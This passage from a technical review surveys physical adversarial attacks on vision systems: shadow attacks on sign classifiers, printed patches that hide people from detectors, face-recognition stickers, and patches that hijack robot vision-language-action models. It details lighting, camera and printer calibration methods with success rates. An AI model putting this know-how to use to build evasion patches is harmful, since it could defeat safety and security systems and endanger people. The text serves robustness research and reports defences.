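| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

The random-spot results matter most for EOT because they show errors that uneven light can cause without anybody searching for them. However, the loss is hard to attribute to light alone, since the generator redraws the whole picture. GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 for naturalness on a four-point scale and the randomly relit versions between 2.24 and 2.56. The largest network, EVA-CLIP, lost the least, so the results may overstate the problem for today's much larger models. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) ran such tests with real localised lights, on the grounds that earlier studies of these models' robustness to light were mostly digital.

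Simple masks give a cleaner comparison. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, added 12 fixed brightness patterns to small test images and multiplied each pattern by a strength k. These are offsets, not gains, so black and white areas shift by the same amount. Two of their formulas simplify, for images 32 pixels wide, to

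mask 1 = 100 − 30x/32 − 70y/32
mask 2 = 50 + 10(x − y)/32

where x and y give the pixel's position. Both average 50. Mask 1 is a steep slope from 100 to 0, and mask 2 is nearly flat, between 40 and 60. Comparing them shows what the slope adds when the average darkening stays the same. The next table gives the results at k = −1.4 for the network VGG16 on two standard image collections, as the percentage by which accuracy fell from its level on unaltered images.

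| Mask | Change in brightness, out of 255 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, nearly even | 56 to 84 darker | 8.9% | 29.7% |
| 1, steep slope | 0 to 140 darker | 9.2% | 31.2% |
| 12, two halves | one about 80 darker, the other about 80 lighter | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| 9, stripes | alternately about 70 darker and 70 lighter | 65.6% | 88.6% |

The slope did little harm beyond that of the darkening itself, adding 1.5 percentage points or less in all eight pairings of network and image collection that Jain and colleagues tested. Sharp-edged masks did far more harm, and stripes did the most. A designer of EOT simulations might conclude that modeling hard-edged shadows is more urgent than modeling smooth gradients.

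But the masks with edges also have larger jumps in brightness, so edge sharpness is not the only difference. A jump of 140 to 160 levels is roughly what a strong shadow causes on white paint, but a real shadow would hardly change black paint, and these masks shift both. The results also come from whole images a few dozen pixels wide, not from a pattern on an object.

### Shadows on real signs

Zhong and colleagues went furthest in checking a non-uniform model against real light, although their attack is the shadow itself, with no printed pattern. They simulate a triangular shadow on a road sign by multiplying the lightness inside the triangle by a coefficient k, and search for a triangle that makes a classifier misread the sign. At k = 0.43, the average they had measured, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of test images for a classifier of American signs and 90.47% for one of German signs. At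 k = 0.70, a much weaker shadow, it succeeded on 72.71% and 66.73%. They excluded images in which the sign was already dark.

For the physical version they used EOT, drawing k at random in each simulated view to allow for error in the estimated shadow strength. Outdoors, they cast the shadow on a speed limit 25 sign and filmed it while the camera approached. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as speed limit 35. Indoors, with a flashlight in a dark stairwell, it misread 95% to 100% of the frames for each of four signs. They drew the box around the outdoor sign by hand, so the test did not involve a detector.

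These videos are good evidence that a flat triangle with one gain in LAB is close enough to a real cast shadow to fool a classifier in the same way. They do not show how much randomising k contributed, because Zhong and colleagues did not film a sign with a shadow optimised for one fixed k.

If a shadow alone can make a classifier fail, a failure on a shaded sign with a printed patch may be due to the shadow. Tests of attack success under uneven light therefore need a control with the same sign and shadow but no patch.

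Training can reduce this sensitivity. When Zhong and colleagues added random shadows to their training images, the success rate of their digital attack fell from about 98% to 59% on American signs and from about 90% to 74% on German ones, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.1 points. Jain and colleagues retrained VGG16 on masked images, which restored its CIFAR-10 accuracy under stripes to about 95% of its original level. Under their mask 6, a broad central patch of darkness that was not in the training set, the retrained network recovered only about 53% of its original accuracy, even though training had included a milder mask of the same shape.

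Robustness gained this way can hide a new weakness. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) examines models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, a single spotlight disrupted such a model, and training it on randomly varied light seemed to fix the problem. Experiments with real robots then showed that the model had only learned to ignore colour.

### Uneven light inside EOT since 2025

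Two recent attacks on person detectors simulate uneven light during optimisation, and both were tested on real clothes. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength, colour temperature and direction of the light while a 3D model of a person walks. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) relights a 3D model of a person with maps of the light arriving from all directions. Both compute the shading with a renderer instead of applying a gain map to a flat image.

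Neither paper isolates what the lighting contributes in photographs. Zhou and colleagues filmed their garments from several heights and directions, indoors and outdoors, so the light changed along with the viewpoint and setting. Wang and colleagues report that their clothing evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, but their main comparisons vary the pattern's tiles, the distance and the angle while leaving the relighting unchanged. Other physical tests, such as Zheng and colleagues' test at five light levels, vary the strength of the light but not its distribution.

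Testing this is difficult partly because, as Yuan and Zhang point out, each photograph records only one lighting condition, and repeating a test under many conditions takes a lot of work. Researchers could still learn something from a small test. They would photograph two printed patterns, made identically except that EOT used uniform gains for one and gain maps for the other, under the same cast shadows and under even light. Photographing a plain grey card in the pattern's place would record the actual gain at each point, so they could also check whether their simulated maps resemble the real ones.

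## Camera response, clipping and coloured light

Even a grey card shows the light on a pattern only after the camera has processed it. A per-channel gain can model exposure and white balance, but not clipping or most tone curves.

Other steps depend on neighbouring pixels or on chance, so a rule that converts each pixel value separately cannot describe them. Sharpening exaggerates edges, so where an area of 0.4 meets one of 0.6, the camera may store 0.35 and 0.65 at the boundary. Noise reduction and JPEG compression tend to remove fine contrasts. Noise matters most in dim light, because a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1% from shot to shot, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10%.

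Image processing differs enough between cameras to decide whether a faint attack works. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) ran raw sensor files through two commercial image processors and two simple software ones, then gave the results to the same classifier. Files altered to produce a chosen wrong label through one commercial processor succeeded 93.5% of the time. When the same files went through the other commercial processor, the classifier gave any wrong label only 28.4% of the time. The alterations were small and made directly to the raw data, so these figures may not apply to bold printed patches.

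### Why clipping cannot be undone

Suppose two parts of a pattern have the values 0.6 and 0.9, and brighter light doubles them to 1.2 and 1.8. The camera stores both as 1.0, its maximum value. Halving the stored values gives 0.5 for both, so it doesn't recover the original difference.

Clipping also shifts colours, since one channel usually reaches the ceiling before the others. Doubling an orange of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) gives (1.0, 1.0, 0.6), a pale yellow. Many cameras soften the effect with a tone curve that flattens gradually near maximum brightness. The two areas might then come out as 0.96 and 0.99, a difference of about eight levels on a 0–255 scale that noise and compression can easily hide.

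A simulation that includes clipping computes

v' = min(1, max(0, αv + β))

Clipping adds one nonlinearity to the global affine model. The slope is α between the two limits and zero beyond them, so a simulated view in which a pixel clips contributes no gradient for that pixel. If the simulation omits clipping, the classifier receives pixel values of 1.2 and 1.8, and the optimiser can lower its loss by using a contrast that disappears in a real camera, which would store both values at the upper limit.

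Clipping is common over the ranges that researchers sample. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, list the widely used EOT settings as a contrast of 0.5 to 1.5 for camera parameters and a brightness shift of up to ±0.25 for illumination. If the contrast value simply multiplies the stored value, a pixel of 0.8 exceeds 1 in about a quarter of the draws and a white pixel in half of them.

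Papers use "clip" for several operations, but only clipping after the lighting change, as in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, imitates overexposure. The EOT procedure of Athalye and colleagues keeps the pattern between 0 and 1 so that its colours are valid before any light falls on it. Phan and colleagues clip for a similar reason, to keep the altered raw image within its valid range. The percentile method in REAP can never clip a patch, because it maps every patch value to between two values measured on the sign. On an overexposed sign, it would therefore preserve differences among a patch's pale colours that a real camera would lose.

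A uniform shift in colour values can have little effect on a patch attack if none of the values clip. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) tested a patch after adding the same number to every colour value, chosen so that none overflowed. The patch's success rate hardly changed, whereas blurring the patch reduced it considerably. The test does not show how clipping would affect the patch.

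### A printed patch in an overexposed scene

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested this in *Breaking the Illusion* on a small indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They varied the light from 4 to 61 lux. Even the top of that range is dim, as offices usually have several hundred lux.

They printed two patches on ordinary paper. The global patch, tested on the detector YOLOv3, is meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the picture. The local patch, tested on YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides. They fixed the exposure time because automatic exposure would have compensated for changes in light at the cost of more noise. The chosen exposure gave a natural-looking picture at medium brightness, so stronger light could overexpose it.

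Dimming the scene hardly affected the global patch. When the picture became bright enough to clip, the patch stopped working, and the detector's mean average precision (mAP) rose to its level without the patch. A digital copy of the patch stayed effective across the whole brightness range.

The two ranges were difficult to match. Light meter readings rose 15-fold, but brightness calculated from the photographs rose only 3.6-fold, from 68 to 243. Schack and colleagues attribute the mismatch to exposure settings, the spread of light in the room and the position of the meter. The camera's tone curve may explain much of the mismatch, since a gamma of 2.2 turns a 15-fold change in light into a 3.4-fold change in stored values.

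Clipping is the most likely reason the printed patch failed, but the experiment does not separate its effect from other possible causes. The print had paler colours and softer edges than the file, and the digital patch was generally stronger. Schack and colleagues do not report whether their software clipped the digitally brightened images. If it did not, the digital patch kept contrasts that the printed one lost.

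The local patch behaved differently. As the light increased from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the picture of the person fell from 0.63 to 0.01, so the attack grew stronger. For the tennis racket, confidence rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.75 at 50 lux, so the attack grew weaker. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch may have had fewer bright spots and so less clipping, but they call for more tests. Brighter light can therefore strengthen or weaken a patch attack, even in the same room with the same camera.

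### Why a coloured lamp is hard to imitate

The same team also lit the scene with a colour-changing lamp. In their main example, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the best-matched simulation, so the simulation made the patch look far more effective than it was.

The real patch failed when the lamp's hue was between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from sky blue to magenta. Changing the hue digitally had only a slight effect, and at different hues. Without the patch, the detector performed consistently under every real lamp colour, so the coloured light evidently weakened the patch rather than the detector.

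To get the best match, Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network on photographs of the scene under different lights. For each one, the network chose brightness, contrast, hue and saturation settings to apply to a photograph taken in natural light. They used 23 photographs for training, 4 for validation and 1 for testing. The mean squared error was 0.5327, which would be implausibly large for pixel values from 0 to 1. The error was probably calculated on standardised values, in which case the settings left about half of the variation unexplained.

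The four settings (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) could not have reproduced the lamp, because in their usual form none of them can tint a neutral grey. Brightness and contrast apply the same change to all three channels, and a grey has no hue to rotate and no saturation to increase. A bluish lamp that multiplies red, green and blue by 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 turns a grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.2, 0.25, 0.5). It turns red paint of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into a dark red of (0.32, 0.05, 0.1), while rotating the paint's hue to blue would give a bright blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

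A separate gain for each channel would handle both colours in this example, but Schack and colleagues did not try it. Their result is good evidence against imitating coloured light with hue and saturation settings, but little evidence about the per-channel affine model. That model would also be inaccurate under a strong blue lamp, because the lamp can clip the blue channel while red and green stay dark, and it lights near objects more than far ones.

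The experiment was also small, with one scene, two patches and older detectors, although Schack and colleagues repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second webcam. They made the patches with existing methods, and rotation is the only training transformation they mention for the global patch. A patch optimised for overexposure and coloured light might have done better.

### When the rest of the scene changes the pattern

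Light of 61 lux could overexpose the picture only because the exposure was fixed. Most cameras adjust exposure to the whole scene, which can greatly change the pixel values recorded for a pattern.

In this example, a simple camera sets its gain to bring the average light from the scene to 0.18, a common target for mid-grey. Three areas of a pattern send the camera 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30 units of light, and these amounts stay fixed while the background changes. The table gives the stored values with a gamma of 2.2.

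| Average light from the scene | Camera gain | Dark area | Middle area | Pale area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (bright sky) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 (hedge) | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 (night) | 6.0 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving the pattern from the sky to the hedge multiplies its stored values by about 1.9, well outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range that several papers sample. Against the night background, the middle and pale areas both clip. Real cameras often give more weight to the centre of the frame or to faces, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

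White balance can do the same to colour. One simple rule assumes that every scene averages to grey. In front of a brick wall whose average light is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), this rule halves red relative to green and blue, so a grey patch of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) becomes a blue-green (0.15, 0.3, 0.3). Cameras use more careful estimates, but these also depend on the whole picture.

A model that picks a gain and offset for the patch alone leaves out the fact that the camera sets exposure and white balance for the whole image. Random draws may include the right gain but pair it with the wrong background, such as a patch brightened as if at night in front of a daylight sky. A large patch also affects the exposure, so making it paler darkens the whole photograph. A simulation could capture both effects by inserting the patch first and then applying one exposure and one white balance to the complete image.

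Physical tests give some reason to think the camera affects patch strength, though they do not isolate the effect of automatic exposure. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes patches trained with random brightness and contrast. Under controlled laboratory lighting, their strength changed erratically as the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away, and the researchers suspected that losses in the imaging process and ambient light were responsible. Photographing one patch under one lamp, first against black cloth and then against white, would test the effect of automatic exposure more directly.

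### Predicting colours under a brighter lamp

Instead of guessing a range of gains, researchers can measure how colours change with the light. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, did this for printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. They used polynomial texture maps, a computer-graphics technique that describes a change in colour with a fitted polynomial. Theirs had degree 3, and in its simplest form, for a single channel, such a polynomial is

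v' = a + bv + cv² + dv³

Here v is a colour value under the baseline light and v' is the predicted value under another light level. When c and d are zero, the formula reduces to a gain and an offset. The c and d terms let it follow a tone curve.

For example, suppose a brighter lamp maps stored values of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.97, a curve that flattens towards white. The best straight line differs from these values by up to 0.12. The cubic v' = 2.33v − 1.78v² + 0.43v³ fits them almost exactly, although a cubic can always pass through four points.

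During optimisation, the software converted the colours of the frames to match the light level in each photograph of the wearer, then added the frames digitally. The conversion used polynomials, which have simple derivatives, so gradients could pass back through it to the pattern.

For the lighting test, Sharif and colleagues placed a 150-watt lamp about 45 degrees to the wearer's left and used a dimmer to vary the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They optimised each pattern on 20 photographs taken at five evenly spaced light levels, then printed the eyeglass frames and recorded 40 video frames per attack, eight at each level. Three team members wore the glasses, standing at a fixed distance with their heads still, and tried both dodging and impersonation against four networks.

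Excluding the baseline light level, dodging succeeded in 96% of the frames on average and impersonation in 61%. Impersonation success ranged from 0% for one combination of wearer and network to 100% for four others. In a statistical model of all the physical tests, the light level had no significant effect on success.

Sharif and colleagues repeated the dodging attacks for one wearer without the light model, and the success rate fell from 88% to 40%. The test covered only one person and four networks, and the drop was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06).

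The spectacle test compared a cubic model with no lighting model, so it does not show that a cubic is better than a gain and an offset. Cubic models did no better than linear ones on REAP's signs, though those signs have only a few colours to fit. The spectacle test also used the same lamp, room and light levels for optimisation and evaluation. It therefore shows that frames can be optimised for measured conditions, but not how they would perform under a different lamp.

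### Simulating the camera during optimisation

The image processors inside cameras are harder to model than a lamp because their designs are secret and, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out, they provide no derivatives for backpropagation. Researchers therefore train neural networks to imitate them.

Phan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the chip. Its output looked like the real chip's, but attacks built from its gradients often failed on the chip itself. They had to train the model further on slightly altered images, so that it also predicted how the chip responds to small changes. For photometric models generally, a low average pixel error does not guarantee a useful gradient.

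*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how cameras affect printed patches that hide people from detectors. Bold patches work better with some cameras than others. An established patch hid its wearer in 35% of photographs from a Canon camera and in none of the iPhone photographs of the same scene.

Their imitation network has six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. The optimiser alternates between improving the patch with the camera settings fixed and searching for camera settings that weaken the patch. Wei and colleagues compared this search with random settings, as in EOT, and with no camera simulation, using 20 photographs per patch and camera. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

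| Camera simulation | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| Random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| Settings chosen to weaken the patch | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 96 |

Random camera settings gave no improvement on average. The gain came from searching for the most damaging settings, which resembles maxima over transformation (MaxOT) more than EOT. Random settings probably didn't help because most of them are easy for the patch to withstand, so averaging over them does little to make it more robust. The test covered only one detector, and each single-camera figure could shift by 10 points or more by chance.

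JPEG compression of the photographs, tested as a defence, lowered the strongest patch's ASR only from 95.8% to 93.3%. It raised the ASR of the other two patches by about 21 points, to roughly 90%, and Wei and colleagues do not explain why. Training the detector on the strongest patch worked much better, cutting that patch's ASR in the photographs to zero and lowering the detector's average precision on images without patches by only 0.4 points.

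The simulation still leaves out much of the camera's behaviour. Wei and colleagues run only the patch through the imitation network and then paste it into the picture, so the background cannot influence the patch's exposure or white balance. They trained the network on processed photographs from a public collection instead of raw sensor data, and they acknowledge that it does not model exposure time, aperture or ISO.

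Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, use a similar network for patterns that a projector casts onto a face. Their supplementary material gives a range for each of the six settings, including a gamma from 0.4 to 2.0, which maps a mid-grey of 0.5 to values between 0.76 and 0.25. Gamma alone cannot push a pale colour past the maximum value. These settings also omit exposure, although overexposure caused the printed patch to fail in the indoor scene of Schack and colleagues.

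## Printing and colour calibration

The networks that imitate a camera take a pattern's digital colours as input, but a real camera photographs ink on paper, whose colours never quite match those in the file. Researchers handle the mismatch by penalising colours the printer cannot make, moving colours into the printer's range, treating the error as random, or measuring it and building it into the simulation.

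### Ink and paper

Most printers have only a few inks and make intermediate colours by covering more or less of the paper with tiny dots. Liu (2019), in lecture slides on colour management, lists the eight colours that cyan, magenta and yellow can produce this way. They are bare paper, the three inks alone, blue (cyan and magenta), red (magenta and yellow), green (cyan and yellow) and black (all three). From a distance the dots blur together, and the simplest model takes a weighted average:

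ρ_c = a₁ρ₁,c + a₂ρ₂,c + … + a₈ρ₈,c

Here a_i is the share of the area that colour i covers, ρ_i,c is its albedo in channel c, and the shares add to 1. In one of Liu's examples, 75% of the paper stays bare, 12.5% carries magenta, and 12.5% carries magenta and yellow together. With plausible albedos of (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) for paper, (0.70, 0.10, 0.40) for magenta and (0.65, 0.08, 0.05) for the red overlap, the result is (0.84, 0.70, 0.73), a pale pink. Real prints are usually darker because ink spreads and light scatters sideways inside the paper.

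An average of colours cannot be more vivid than the most vivid of them, so the eight colours limit the printer's gamut, the range of colours it can make. Real inks are also impure. Cyan ink should absorb only red light, but it absorbs some green too, so lowering the red value in the file also lowers the green value in the photograph. A separate gain and offset for each channel cannot reproduce this effect.

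The paper used for printing also affects colour. *Effects of Gray Balance and Tone Reproduction on CCA*, a presentation on matching colours across print processes, compares three standard printing conditions for uncoated paper and four for coated. It attributes some of the visible differences to differences in gamut and paper white. Two prints can differ even when made with the same material and machine, as Athalye and colleagues found with their 3D prints.

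### Penalising unprintable colours

The non-printability score comes from the 2016 work on eyeglass frames by Sharif and colleagues. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) writes it as

NPS = Σ over pixels x of ( min over c in C of ‖x − c‖² )

where C is a list of printable colours. Each pixel pays the squared distance to its nearest printable colour. The designer multiplies the total by a weight and adds it to the attack's loss, so the optimiser uses an unprintable colour only if the gain in attack strength is worth the penalty.

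Suppose C contains a dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) and an off-white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) is closest to the dull red, so its penalty is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.17. A pixel that differs from the dull red by 0.05 in each channel has a penalty of 0.0075.

The formula varies between papers. *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (2022), which paints patterns onto 3D models, uses the plain distance instead of its square. With this formula the two pixels score 0.41 and 0.09, so the penalty for the pure red is about five times that for the near miss, compared with 23 times under the squared version. Minimising the squared score therefore mainly reduces large errors and leaves many small ones, while minimising the plain distance also reduces small errors.

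A more serious problem is where the list C comes from. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* criticises both the 2016 score and later work on printed clothing for using a fixed reference palette instead of measuring the printer in use. Sharif and colleagues, however, describe their score as the distance to colours that "our printer" can produce. Both descriptions could be fair, since a list measured on one printer becomes a fixed palette when someone else reuses it.

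The score also cannot predict how a colour will look when printed. A printer may be able to produce a colour but still print a different one when the file specifies it. The 2016 frames therefore also needed a colour map to correct the printer's errors.

The best evidence that printability matters is a statistical model that Sharif and colleagues fitted in 2019 to all the photographs from their physical tests. An increase in the non-printability score from 0 to 1, its full rescaled range, was associated with the odds of fooling the network being multiplied by 0.34 (p < 0.01). If the most printable frames succeeded 90% of the time, for example, the least printable would succeed about 75% of the time. The evidence is observational, though, and frames for difficult targets may need extreme colours but fail for reasons other than colour.

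### Moving colours into the measured gamut

In the same 2019 work, Sharif and colleagues measured their printer's gamut directly. They printed an image containing all 2²⁴ RGB colours (about 16.8 million), photographed it, and computed the convex hull of the photographed colours. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and it consists of every weighted average of the points. They then replaced each colour x in their pictures of eyeglasses with the nearest colour inside the hull H:

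x′ = the h in H that minimises ‖x − h‖

A photograph can hardly resolve 16.8 million separate colours, but the convex hull depends only on the outermost ones. A few noisy pixels can therefore enlarge it. The hull also covers any concave regions of the true gamut, so it may include colours that the printer cannot make.

Like the score, the hull does not determine which value the designer should put in the file. Suppose printing and photographing turn a grey value v into 0.7v + 0.1. The photographed greys run from 0.1 to 0.8, so the method lowers pure white from 1.0 to 0.8. But if the designer prints 0.8, it comes out as 0.66. To get 0.8 in the photograph, the file must contain 1.0.

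The mapping did not keep the finished frames printable either. Sharif and colleagues applied it to 16,680 pictures of ordinary frames and trained a generator network to imitate them. They then trained the generator further to fool face recognition, which could push the colours back out of range. For impersonation under varied head poses, they tried 22 targets to find one that worked for each of 12 combinations of wearer and network. They attribute the ten failures mainly to frames with many pixels close to pure black or white, which the printer could not reproduce. Their average success rate of 68% excludes those ten.

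### Learning the map from a photographed chart

EOT can treat all colour error from printing as random, without measuring the printer. Athalye and colleagues use per-channel gains of 0.7 to 1.3 and offsets of up to 0.15 either way, so a digital value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

A colour calibration map replaces most of that range with a prediction. The designer prints a chart of known colours d₁, d₂, …, photographs it, and reads off the colours p₁, p₂, … that the camera stored. Then the designer fits a function f that minimises

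Σ ‖f(d_i) − p_i‖²

and passes the pattern through f in every simulated view. All three outputs of f can depend on all three inputs, so f can describe the impure inks that defeat a per-channel rule. Since f has usable derivatives, the optimiser can work through it.

Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, used this approach for PadvFace, which designs forehead stickers. Their chart had 512 colours, each in a 40-by-40-pixel square. They photographed it from 50 cm in the room where they would later test the stickers, averaged the pixels in each square, and trained a small neural network on the pairs of original and photographed colours.

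Two papers from 2026 calibrate patches for robots in a similar way. Both attack vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fitted an even smaller network to a photographed colour board. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, photographed a chart with the robot's own camera and fitted a third-order polynomial. For red, its full form is

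r′ = a₀ + a₁r + a₂g + a₃b + a₄r² + a₅rg + … + a₁₉b³

with 20 terms per channel. They do not state whether they kept the mixed terms, such as rg.

| Map | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| One gain and offset per channel | 6 |
| Full third-order polynomial | 60 |
| Network in *TRAP* | 387 |
| Network in PadvFace | about 700 |

PadvFace's chart provides 1,536 measured values, so even the largest of these maps has fewer parameters than measurements. The network reproduced its own chart closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0001.

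The colour network did much worse on a real sticker than on the chart. The mean squared error between the digital file and a photograph of the printed sticker was 0.014, and the network reduced it to 0.006. This lowered the root mean square error from about 30 to 20 levels out of 255. The remaining squared error was still about 60 times the error on the chart. The chart consists of large plain squares, and averaging over each one hides noise and blur. A sticker has fine detail, which the printer and the lens soften, and no function that converts one colour at a time can undo that.

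### What PadvFace's colour module added

Zheng and colleagues tested the colour module on three people chosen at random from their ten volunteers. Each wore two versions of a sticker meant to stop ArcFace from recognising them, one optimised with the module and one without. They measured the similarity between photographs of each person wearing the sticker and an ordinary picture of the same person. Lower similarity means a stronger attack.

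| What the person wore | Person 01 | Person 02 | Person 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Sticker made without the colour module | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Sticker made with the colour module | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The module reduced similarity further for all three, by 0.05 on average. The uncalibrated stickers had reduced it by about 0.62, so the module accounts for only about 8% of the total fall. Whether it changes the system's decision depends on the similarity threshold, which Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out of the measure.

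Three people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the colour module made no difference, it would still come out ahead for all three one time in eight. The results also vary a good deal between sets of measurements. Two of the paper's comparisons include the same version of PadvFace, tested on the same three volunteers (not the three in the colour module test) with the same neutral expression and light. Their similarities were 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 in one comparison and 0.50, 0.44 and 0.50 in the other. The paper does not explain the difference, which is several times larger than the effect of the colour module.

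PadvFace also did better in a larger comparison over all ten volunteers, lowering the average similarity to 0.31, against 0.38 for AdvHat, an earlier sticker attack. But it optimised its stickers on easier simulated conditions first, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the colour module.

Neither robot study measured how much calibration helps. Huang and colleagues show pictures in which the calibrated simulation looks much closer to the real scene. Their printed patch altered the robot's reasoning at least once in 13 of 15 trials and made it complete the attacker's task in 5, but every trial used calibration. Ye and colleagues report 8 successes in 15 trials, against 4 in 15 for an older attack, but did not test a patch without the colour map.

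### Calibration against randomisation

Calibration can correct systematic errors, such as a printer always making blues too dark, because a colour map can predict them. Variation from one print or photograph to the next is unpredictable, so randomisation is needed to build in a margin of safety. Random gains and offsets cover both kinds of error, but using them for systematic error requires a wider margin than calibrating first would.

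Suppose that an area of a pattern works only if the camera stores a value of at least 0.5 there, and that printing and capture turn a designed value v into 0.7v + 0.1, give or take 0.05. A designer who has measured this knows that the lowest stored value is 0.7v + 0.05, and so needs v = 0.64. A designer who knows nothing about the printer, and wants the pattern to survive every draw from the ranges of Athalye and colleagues, has to allow for a stored value as low as 0.7v − 0.15, and so needs v = 0.93. The second pattern is much more conspicuous. EOT would give a somewhat lower v than 0.93, because it optimises the average over the draws and not the worst one. Athalye and colleagues expected a finer colour model to make such patterns less conspicuous.

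If the light dims so that the rule becomes 0.5v + 0.1, again give or take 0.05, the calibrated area comes out between 0.37 and 0.47 and fails. The randomised area comes out between 0.51 and 0.61 and still works. The calibration was correct for the original lighting but left no margin for dimmer light.

Randomisation is also more practical when prints vary, because a chart applies only to the print run that produced it. Calibration suits a stable printer and a known camera, and assumes the attacker can photograph a chart in the right place beforehand. Huang and colleagues include this access in their threat model.

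The two approaches combine easily, and each of the three learned maps appears in at least one method that also randomises. Ye and colleagues keep their polynomial fixed and add random brightness changes and noise. The full version of PadvFace applies random contrast and brightness after the colour network. The randomisation then only has to cover the map's errors and changes in the light.

The evidence does not show whether calibrating colour with a chart works better than randomising gains and offsets during optimisation. PadvFace tested its colour module against a version with no colour correction, and neither version randomised the light. A direct comparison would need a sticker optimised with random gains and offsets and no chart.

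### The map under another light

The colours in a photograph of a printed chart depend on the lamp and the camera's exposure and white balance as well as the ink, so a colour map fitted to the photograph brings all of these effects into the simulation. The map can be inaccurate even under the same lamp, because a camera that adjusts to the whole scene may expose a sheet of 512 colours differently from a face with a sticker on it.

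PadvFace provides one test of a fixed colour map under changed light. Zheng and colleagues made the calibration chart at the middle of three brightness levels of one ring lamp, then photographed three volunteers at all three levels. For the version optimised without lighting changes, the average similarity was 0.48 at the middle level and 0.47 and 0.46 at the other two, so the attack was no weaker at the levels not used for calibration.

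The full version, which also randomised contrast and brightness, did better in every comparison, and Zheng and colleagues credit the random lighting. However, its lead in similarity was 0.07 at the middle light level and 0.07 and 0.10 at the others, so most of the lead was present without any change in lighting. The full version was also trained on four facial expressions instead of one, which may explain much of the lead.

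Huang and colleagues report that their patch still worked in different lighting, but they give pictures and no success rates. In the eyeglass tests with a dimmed lamp, Sharif and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a separate polynomial for each light level. Their tests come closest to showing that each light level needs its own calibration, but they tested only one wearer without the polynomials.

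A different kind of lamp should be harder to handle, but none of these numerical tests included one. A camera's red channel adds up light over a broad band of wavelengths, so two inks can give the same total while reflecting different amounts at each wavelength. For example, if the two halves of the band contribute equally, ink A, which reflects 0.5 of the light in each half, gives the same total as ink B, which reflects 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second.

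| Lamp strength in the two halves | Ink A | Ink B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

The two inks match exactly under the first lamp, but ink B is 30% darker under the second, although the total light in the band is the same. This effect, called metamerism, is common with fluorescent and LED lamps, whose light is concentrated in a few narrow parts of the spectrum.

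Metamerism limits what a designer can do with a single chart. Suppose two digital colours print as inks A and B. The map fitted under the first lamp gives both the same output, so any gain, offset or curve applied afterwards treats them identically and cannot reproduce the 30% difference between them. Random brightness applied after the map, as in PadvFace and the work of Ye and colleagues, has this limitation, and so do random per-channel gains applied after the map.

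The remedy is to photograph the same chart under several kinds of lamp, fit a separate map for each lamp, and have EOT sample one at random for every simulated view. This requires a few more photographs but no new mathematics. Projected patterns need a similar calibration for the projector and the surface it shines on.

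## Screens, projectors and flickering lights

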